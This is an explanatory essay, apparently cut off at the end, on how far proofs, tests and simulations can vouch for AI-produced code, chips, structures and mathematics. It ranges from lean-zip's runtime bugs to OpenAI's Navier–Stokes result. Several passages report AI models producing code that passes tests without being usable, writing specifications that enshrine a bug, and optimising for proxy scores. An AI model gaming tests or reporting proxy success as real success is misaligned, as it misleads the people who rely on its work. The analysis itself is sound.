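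People did little of the work on each library. OpenNET describes a converter that automatically turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, after which Claude wrote the proofs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, about an earlier project, calls this kind of converter a "task-level specification generator". People define it once, and the number of verified programs can then grow without further human effort. The converter and the model of the computer are therefore the most important things for people to check, since a mistake in either could affect all 239 results.

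Nobody is going to read the proofs. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of them for the proof assistant Rocq, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the project, perhaps because that figure includes more than the final proofs.

The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification describes, which is far more than showing that it doesn't crash. Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with the 123 libraries as if they were the same task would therefore be misleading. In the same project as the 123 libraries, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a standard compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. That result is a closer comparison to seL4.

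### What exactly did they prove it about?

Anthropic and Theorem verified compiled code, so people don't have to trust the compiler. But the code was for RISC-V processors, and most servers and personal computers use x86. A compiler produces different instructions for each, so the proof for one version doesn't cover the other. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the C library compiled into it. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

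Other projects prove things about a copy of the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents write Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November a second agent had accepted the work on 4,071 functions, and the project had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they apply to CPython's C code only if the copies match it, and the evidence for that is testing.

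Anthropic's project had a similar gap. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases and differed on up to about 850 programs. OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases. If they arose because the formal description itself departed from CPython, the proof couldn't have revealed them.

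### Where verified systems have failed

When a system fails despite a valid proof, the cause is usually a missing requirement, a false assumption about the environment, or reliance on a component that the proof did not cover.

An attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, exposed a requirement missing from a proof of its security. In WPA2, a phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this exchange was secure. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic by blocking the phone's last message. The router then resends its previous message, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that is supposed to make every message's encryption different.

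With the usual WPA2 encryption, the phone combines a message p with a stream of secret bits k, which depends on the key and the counter. The result is p ⊕ k, where ⊕ means XOR applied bit by bit. After the reset, two messages p₁ and p₂ can use the same k. An attacker who intercepts both can compute

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The secret bits cancel out, so anyone who knows or can guess one message can work out the other. The attacker never learns the key, and the theorem from 2005 is still true, but the theorem didn't require a device to install each key only once.

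False assumptions about the environment can be harder to notice, because they often look like harmless simplifications. Companies that publish statistics can protect individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published number barely depends on any one person. The standard proof treats the noise as a real number with unlimited decimal places. Computers round numbers, and the rounding makes some results possible with one person's data and impossible without it. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 how to exploit this. Lean's developers describe a newer system, SampCert, that uses only whole-number noise and has a proof of over 12,000 lines in Lean. Amazon uses it in one of its data-sharing services. Lean's developers also say that a special tool turns the Lean code into the deployed program, so the trusted base includes that tool but not Lean's compiler.

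Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose proofs covered how several servers coordinate their work. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers, but none were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected a protocol to the network, the disk or the operating system. The other five were in specifications or verification tools. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make the stored data inconsistent. The proof assumed that each packet arrives at most once, but the connecting code used a network service that doesn't guarantee this. The bug involved both a false assumption and an unverified component, an overlap that is common where verified parts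 of a system meet unverified ones.

Tests of CompCert gave a similar result. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs. They found bugs in CompCert's front end, which no proof covered at the time, but in about six processor-years of testing they found no wrong output from its verified optimisation stages.

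Yang and colleagues found one problem in CompCert that came from a false assumption. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that had to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could produce an impossible instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such instructions, as the developers had expected.

### A verified compression program

AI-written software has already run into the same trouble. In 2026 ten AI agents rebuilt zlib in Lean without human help, producing a program called lean-zip. One of its main theorems is that, for any data d under 1 gigabyte,

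decompress(compress(d)) = d.

A later version lets the user of the function choose the limit, which had been fixed. By itself, the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, which is the empty-list problem again. But such a program would fail the zlib test suite, which lean-zip passed.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, describes asking a Claude agent to attack lean-zip over a weekend. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried almost 106 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

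One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Ordinary unzip programs handle such a file without trouble.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If a file specified n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug, so it affected other Lean programs too, including some with no proofs.

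These tests support the use of verification, since both bugs were outside the code that the proofs covered. They also show that "verified" is a poor description of a whole product, because an attacker can target the parts that the proofs don't cover. Keles complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

### Can AI write the specification too?

In the late 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs of programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems, because nobody would want to read and discuss such long, dull proofs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, explains why engineers have become interested in verification anyway. AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand, so engineers need other evidence that the programs work, and AI makes proofs easier to produce.

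In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann relies on the checker to reject invalid proofs, but that doesn't protect against a bad specification. If an AI system specifies that a sorting program's output must be in order, but omits that it must contain the same items as the input, the checker will accept a valid proof for a program that loses items. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifications and models of the system have become the bottleneck. This is probably right, although Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in the question.

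AI-written specifications were unreliable in 2025. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean for a benchmark called VERINA. Only about half of the best model's specifications were both strict enough to rule out wrong programs and loose enough to allow right ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so this figure is a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting danger is that a model may write the specification by reading the code. If a sorting program drops repeated numbers by mistake, the model may write that each number should appear once in the output. It can then prove that the program meets a specification that requires the bug.

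Tolmach and Klaus point out that formalising code with AI is still an excellent way to find bugs. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise one of the company's software tools, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. A bug found this way is useful even if the specification is incomplete, because people can confirm the bug directly. If a proof turned up no bugs, people would need to look much more closely at what it had left out.

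A chip design can pass a test that never exercises the feature it was meant to check. Suppose an assertion requires that a secret key can't change while a lock is on. If the test plan never turns the lock on, the assertion passes even when the lock doesn't work. Verification takes up more than 60 per cent of chip design time, according to Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, and AI agents now write test plans and assertions for it. They also warn that high scores on the usual benchmarks can mislead, because those benchmarks test small modules and the hard problems arise when many modules have to work together.

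One way to measure a test plan is to plant faults and count how many it catches. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, prepared 31 circuits and four faulty versions of each. Every fault weakened security, for example by leaving out a permission check, and formal tools confirmed that it changed how the circuit behaved. A simple program without AI caught 36 of the 124 faults with tests of 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128 steps, so even the longest tests missed 46 faults.

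Xiao and colleagues then asked AI models for 1,860 test plans. The models' providers accepted 1,857 of the responses as having the right format, but only nine met the rules for running a test. The main cause was that the researchers' instructions left out a rule about resetting the circuit, which their own sample plan also broke. The result therefore doesn't measure how well AI writes test plans or how many faults its plans would miss, but it does show that a plan in the right format can still break the rules for running a test.

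People can test a specification by checking whether it rules out deliberately faulty programs. For a sorting program, they could write one version that returns an empty list and another that drops repeated items. For a chip, even a complete specification of the logic leaves out heat, timing and manufacturing defects, which engineers have to measure on the physical device.

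## What can testing guarantee about a design nobody can explain?

Verification tools for digital circuits operate on zeros and ones. Radio chips handle continuous waves, and their behaviour depends on the exact shape of the metal, so engineers check them by simulating, building and measuring them. Computer searches now produce some radio chip designs, and the chips' makers can't say why the shapes work.

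In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described how to generate such chips in *Nature Communications*. Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said that people "cannot really understand them". The method designs the passive parts of a chip, which are flat pieces of metal that guide, filter or split signals. It divides the available area into a grid of pixels, each with or without metal. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the research, describes a process that works roughly like this:

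1. A simulator calculates how a large number of example layouts respond to radio waves. In particular, it calculates how much of a wave entering at one connection comes out at each of the others.
2. A neural network learns from these examples to predict the response of a new layout.
3. A program generates 4,000 random layouts and keeps those whose predicted responses are closest to the target.
4. The program randomly changes the layouts it kept to produce another 4,000, and repeats the selection.

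The largest grid had 25 × 25 pixels, which allows 2⁶²⁵ layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Designing a chip 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The researchers had some of the designs manufactured, and the chips performed much as the network had predicted.

Sengupta's remark means that people can't say what each piece of metal contributes. They do understand the physics. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, determine what every layout does, and a simulator can solve them.

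The neural network is less reliable than the simulator. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which one extra pixel of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. A network trained on other layouts may miss such a jump, and a search for the best prediction tends to pick layouts whose predicted performance is too high. Saha and colleagues therefore keep a full simulation as the final check.

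Later chips perform better and are no easier to explain. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper by the Princeton group, reports an amplifier with an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent. *AI-Enabled Inverse Design of Harmonic Terminated mmWave PAs and Frequency Doublers* reports a peak of 32 per cent for another amplifier, at 43 GHz. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes how the Princeton group can turn a list of requirements into a complete chip layout. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

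Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California have extended the idea from one layer of metal to as many as seven. Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that their program uses no machine learning. It starts from a recognisable shape such as a spiral, flips pixels at random, runs a full simulation after each change, and keeps the change if it improves the circuit. A commercial factory has made the chips. Chenna says that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain it either.

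Engineers can use measurements of a passive chip to predict its response to signals they never tested. The chip's metal responds linearly to ordinary signals, so the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. Since every signal is a sum of pure tones, engineers who have measured the response to tones across a band can predict the response to any signal in that band, at least under the conditions of the measurement. They can do this without understanding the layout because the theory they rely on applies to all linear devices. Computer programs aren't linear in this way, and amplifiers stop being linear near full power.

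### The rule of three

When no theory connects the tested cases to the others, people have to rely on counting. Suppose a device fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If the failure rate p is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. The chance is smaller if p is larger, so after n trials without a failure, people can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about one in a thousand. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

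The rule works for any device, whether or not anyone understands it, but it demands an enormous number of trials when failures have to be very rare. In civil aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is less than one per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli used this kind of calculation in 1993 to argue that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it.

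Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 34 years, but only for faults that vary from copy to copy, such as a bad solder joint. A design mistake is present in every copy, so testing many copies under the same conditions would show little more than testing one. If engineers change the design to fix a fault, they have to start counting again unless they can show that the change affected nothing else.

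Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated how likely a device that has never failed is to keep working. If people initially treat every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A device that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another thousand. To expect more than this, people need some other reason to think the device is reliable.

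### When the test differs from use

The rule of three applies only to the conditions that the trials sample. Suppose a share s of real use falls outside those conditions. In the worst case the device always fails there, so the trials show only that

p ≤ (1 − s) · 3/n + s.

If s is 1 per cent, no number of trials can bring the bound below 1 per cent.

A mismatch between test conditions and real use can be hard to spot. Engineers at de Havilland pressurised a section of cabin from the Comet, the first jet airliner, roughly 16,000 times before it cracked, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. The test section lasted longer because the engineers had first put it under twice the normal pressure to check its strength. This had stretched the metal at the corners of the windows and left it in compression, which slowed the growth of cracks. No Comet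 in service had been put under such high pressure.

People may not know which conditions to vary when they test an evolved design. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip whose connections software can rewrite. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's logic cells but had no clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps digital circuits in step. A program tested 50 random configurations on the chip itself, combined and altered the best ones to make new configurations, and repeated the process for several thousand generations. The final circuit separated the two tones almost perfectly.

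Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. They must have influenced the other cells through some physical effect that a simulation of the logic would leave out, perhaps electromagnetic coupling or an interaction through the power supply. The circuit worked across a range of about 10 °C, the range the chip had experienced during evolution, and got worse outside it. It also got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, where the cells were supposed to be identical.

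Thompson ran every test on the real device, but used only one patch of one chip at around room temperature. The resulting circuit could therefore rely on anything that stayed constant during the tests, including properties no designer would have thought to list. Thompson later tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, which produced a more robust circuit.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

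A search that runs entirely in simulation can't exploit the quirks of a particular chip. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), by Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, describes such a search. An interferometric detector splits a laser beam, sends the two parts along arms several kilometres long, and recombines them to measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. The researchers defined a very general arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and an algorithm adjusted all the settings to make the simulated detector more sensitive. For some kinds of signal, the best designs could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe as the best earlier ones. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could detect signals from up to about 3.7 times as far away.

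Nobody has built these detectors, so a real one might suffer from noise that the simulation leaves out. The first designs baffled the physicists, who had simulation results well before they had any explanation. They removed the unnecessary parts, studied what was left, and recovered some of the principles. One design sends light round an additional ring several kilometres long, which the team eventually recognised as a way to reduce quantum noise. Russian physicists had worked out this method decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in practice. Physicists who know the principle can tell which parts of the design the improvement depends on and what could spoil it, though they would still need to build the detector to test it.

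Simulation and measurement both support the radio chip designs. When a chip performs as Maxwell's equations predict, an effect like the one in Thompson's circuit can't be contributing much under the measurement conditions.

### What an explanation adds to a test

Suppose engineers measure a device's performance f(x) at temperatures x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Their results fit f(x), but they fit

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

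just as well, whatever the value of c, because the extra term is zero at every tested temperature. To rule it out, engineers have to know something else about the device. Between two tested temperatures it may be enough to know that performance changes smoothly. Far beyond the last one, the extra term can be huge even if c is small, so they need to know what would make the device fail.

This knowledge can also replace years of testing. Many of the processes that wear out chips speed up with heat by a factor of

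exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the temperature in use, T₂ is the temperature in the test (both measured from absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the process. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, one hour at 125 °C ages a chip as much as 78 hours at 55 °C. If a thousand chips survive a thousand hours at 125 °C, this counts as 78 million hours of use, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one per 26 million hours.

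The calculation is valid only if the chips fail through the process that has that value of E. The materials in an AI-designed chip are ordinary, so much of what engineers know about wear still applies. But pixelated layouts can contain unusual shapes, such as squares of metal that touch only at a corner. Someone who knew that most of the current flowed through one of these corners would know where to look for early damage.

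Engineers can find the safety margin of a design they don't understand by increasing the load on a prototype until it breaks, but the result applies only to that kind of load under the conditions tested. If six conditions matter and each has ten levels, there are a million combinations to test. Engineers who understand the device can skip combinations that make no difference and concentrate on the dangerous ones.

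An explanation is most obviously useful when a design fails, but engineers have no established way to find out why a pixelated chip has missed its target. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) scanned the electric field above an AI-designed filter to look for clues. The filter passes signals up to 7 GHz and blocks at least 99 per cent of the power above 9.5 GHz. At frequencies it passes, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, much as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, standing waves formed, and above it the energy stayed near the input. These patterns partly resemble those in conventional filters, but the researchers' account of what individual pixels do is still tentative.

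A language model may be able to give a more detailed explanation. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave layouts as text to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to translate each one into a circuit of familiar parts, such as capacitors and coils. Without a calculator or simulator, the model identified the main connections correctly in all 22 layouts. The responses it predicted had roughly the right shape, but for designs found by a search, it placed their features at frequencies about 16 per cent too low.

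Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications. The model could change up to 12 pixels in each and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one design, the model identified a piece of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to the ground, and changed two pixels to connect it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels. The simulation gave 0.46, which means the share of power lost fell from about 17 to 10 per cent.

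An accurate prediction about an untried change is good evidence that the model had learned something about that design. The five successes out of seven are harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't test whether random changes or an ordinary search would have done as well with five simulations. The model also underestimated loss at 80 GHz by about a quarter on average. All of this took place in simulation, so nobody has yet shown that the repairs work on a real chip.

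Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Academia x Industry* that students and designers sometimes can't explain why an AI-generated solution works. They argue that validation without such an explanation typically falls short of what a chip needs, because mistakes are so expensive to fix after manufacture. They also report that some people let AI produce both a design and its tests, despite the long-standing practice of keeping the two separate. If the AI misunderstands a requirement, the same mistake can appear in both, and the design will pass its tests.

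### Does it matter if it works?

Doctors and engineers have long relied on things without knowing why they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work. Engineers built steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics. A good clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing why, and it seems unfair to hold a chip design to a stricter standard.

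That reply would be hard to improve on for a phone chip, because a failure would only drop a call and the manufacturer can measure each chip before selling it.

The comparison is weaker when a failure could kill people. Aspirin and anaesthetics have been used in a vast number of patients. A new design has no such record, and building one takes years even if a program produced the design in six minutes. A good record is also weak evidence of safety under new conditions. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a remarkably safe sedative, but its maker had not tested whether it could harm a fetus. It caused severe malformations in thousands of babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Regulators responded mainly by requiring better tests. They still approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, but they limit the approval to particular uses and doses and keep collecting reports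 of harm.

### An AI-designed wind platform

Large structures are harder to test than drugs or chips, because engineers can't build thousands of them and see how many fail. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. They submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which sets and applies safety rules for ships and offshore structures.

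The system uses a language model to run conventional engineering programs and decide what to do when a calculation fails. One program finds an efficient shape by removing material that carries little load and adding it where stresses are high. The system then scales the shape up to the size of the turbine and adjusts the diameters and thicknesses of the steel tubes. The simulator Zwind calculates how the turbine, platform and mooring lines respond to wind and waves.

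In the simulations, the platform avoided resonance with the turbine's rotation, stayed within the limits for strength and mooring tension, and had a fatigue life acceptable for 25 years of use. It needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1 per cent less than TuQiang, a platform that more than 200 people had developed over two years. These results show that the design meets the limits in the simulated cases if the model is accurate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Zwind can't fully simulate breaking waves or the force of waves slamming into the structure. Engineers would need wave basin tests to check those effects, and a full-scale prototype to support any claim that the platform can survive a typhoon.

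The society gave the design Approval in Principle, which means the concept meets the relevant rules and can go on to detailed design, but doesn't authorise anyone to build the platform. Before approving it, the society's experts asked three rounds of questions, starting with the reasons for the overall design, and the team revised the design during the review. The system had recorded every calculation, so the team could trace a disputed figure to its source. The case therefore doesn't show that certifiers would approve a structure that nobody could explain to them.

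Yu and colleagues also treat the approval as proof that their automated reviewer works. The program scores designs out of 100 and lets the search stop once a design reaches 85. The approved design scored 91, but one pass in one attempt is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 5 per cent. The team submitted no low-scoring designs for comparison. On 11 existing projects, the program's scores correlated fairly well with scores based on classification rules, but the team produced both sets of scores itself.

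Capacity, steel use and cost make up 70 per cent of the automated reviewer's score, and fatigue life only 15 per cent. The system checks strength and stability separately, so a dangerous design shouldn't pass just because it is cheap. But among designs that pass those checks, a high score mostly indicates an economical platform rather than a large safety margin.

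## Can people approve a solution to a problem they cannot state well?

Capacity, steel use and cost are easier to measure than whether a wind platform is good. The automated reviewer's score was therefore a proxy for what people wanted, and a poor solution can score well on a proxy. People can also state a problem exactly, get a correct answer, and then realise they cared about a slightly different problem. For some problems, nobody can yet say what would count as a solution.

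Better translation into Lean wouldn't help in any of these cases, because even a formal statement that perfectly matches what somebody wrote down wouldn't describe what they needed.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity (internal friction) ν, under an outside force f, they are

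∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side contains friction, pressure and the outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means each piece of fluid keeps its volume. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

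The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official version of the problem, which dates from 2000. A solver has to prove one of four statements:

- **A:** In unlimited space with no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever.
- **B:** The same is true of flows that repeat periodically in space.
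- **C:** In unlimited space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
- **D:** The same is true of flows that repeat periodically in space.

(In A and C, further conditions keep the energy finite and make the starting flow and the force fade at large distances.)

C and D include the force on purpose. According to Fefferman, the four options give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". But A and C are not opposites, because both are true if flows blow up only under a specially designed force. If a flow blows up without a force, A is false and C is true, since zero counts as a smooth force.

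OpenAI's proof of September 2026 establishes C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The announcement mentions the force, but the abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* doesn't. A specialist could infer it, since a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it.

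The force makes the problem easier because one can choose the flow first and work out the force afterwards:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

Every volume-preserving flow solves the equations with this f. The hard part is keeping f smooth while u blows up, because the terms on the right become enormous and have to cancel almost exactly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a readable account of how OpenAI's proof does this. The proof starts with an approximate flow whose leftover terms still blow up. It then adds rapid, localised pulses whose average effect cancels those terms, and further corrections leave a smooth force.

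### Did OpenAI solve the wrong problem?

Most specialists wrote the problem without a force because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. After OpenAI's announcement, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved", Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Diego Córdoba, who had developed the forcing approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, thought including a force made complete sense, since every known fluid is under one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official text, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

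Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians showed how much OpenAI's construction depends on the force it uses. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) considers flows that share certain properties with OpenAI's. If the force is real analytic in space, such a flow can't blow up at the point in question. A function is real analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series such as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …. Its values in one small region then determine it everywhere. Zero force and uniform gravity are both real analytic, but OpenAI's force isn't, because it is zero outside a limited region and nonzero inside it.

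Howlett concluded that OpenAI's result "does not—and will never" answer the question that mathematicians care about. That is a reasonable conclusion about this method, but the theorem doesn't rule out blowup without a force in other kinds of flow. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that experts now widely expected blowup to be possible even without a force.

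On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of this. Tao says people had expected their strategy to work. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The result covers both flows in unlimited space and periodic flows, so it shows that A and B are false, and C and D follow.

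| | OpenAI, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside force | smooth and specially designed | none |
| Statements A and B | still open | false |
| Statements C and D | true | true |
| What the Lean code proves | the theorem | the theorem, if a certain numerical profile exists |

The last row matters for anyone who wants to check the November result. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the roughly 600,000 lines of Lean assume that the numerical profile underlying the solution exists. On 21 November Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the file that certifies the profile. They had published only its hash, a short fingerprint that will let people confirm that nobody has changed the file since. Outsiders could therefore check what follows from the profile but could not yet check the profile itself.

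The forced result has also turned out to be useful. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, showed that one can insert a tiny copy of OpenAI's blowup into any smooth flow. If u(x, t) solves the equations with force f(x, t), then λu(λx, λ²t) solves them with force λ³f(λx, λ²t). For large λ this is a smaller and faster copy. Its force is λ³ times as strong, but it acts on a region 1/λ times as wide and for 1/λ² of the time. Suppose one measures a force by taking the square root of the integral of f² over space and adding this up over time. The copy's force then has

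λ³ · λ^(−3/2) · λ^(−2) = λ^(−1/2)

times the size of the original, which shrinks towards zero as λ grows. By this measure, every smooth force has another force arbitrarily close to it that makes a fluid blow up from rest. OpenAI's force therefore isn't an isolated curiosity, although the measure is a lenient one that counts a violent force as small if it is brief and local. Cao and colleagues also proved that the result fails for measures that are much more sensitive to fine detail.

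*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that software should check the answer and people should check the question, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all". The Navier–Stokes case supports the first claim but not the second. OpenAI's theorem answered a question that many people found less interesting than A, but it did no damage because specialists understood the statement and noticed the difference within a day. It would have been worse than no proof if people had taken it to settle A.

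### Code that passes its tests

Tao calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. In that sense, proving even a perfectly chosen theorem is a proxy, but nobody can fake it, because a sound proof checker accepts only a real proof. Most other proxies are easier to satisfy in unwanted ways.

In software, a set of tests usually stands in for a full statement of the problem. Maintainers want code that works, fits in with the rest of the project and is easy to change later, but a test only checks whether the code gives the expected results on chosen inputs.

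METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice measured the difference between code that passes tests and code that is ready to use. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of them. The researchers then read the passing code and judged that none of it was ready to add to the projects. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. They estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical passing solution.

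SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real software problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, but approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI code by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

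Some rejections were about style, but others were because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because they couldn't revise their code in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, so the figure of one half doesn't describe current ones.

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench problems that its models often failed. In at least 59 per cent of the audited problems, the tests rejected working solutions. A solution that fails such a test may reflect the problem more accurately than the test does.

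### When a model aims at the test

A stand-in becomes less reliable once people select for high scores. Suppose a score S is the sum of the true quality Q and an unrelated error E, both normally distributed around zero. Among solutions with score s, the average quality is

s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

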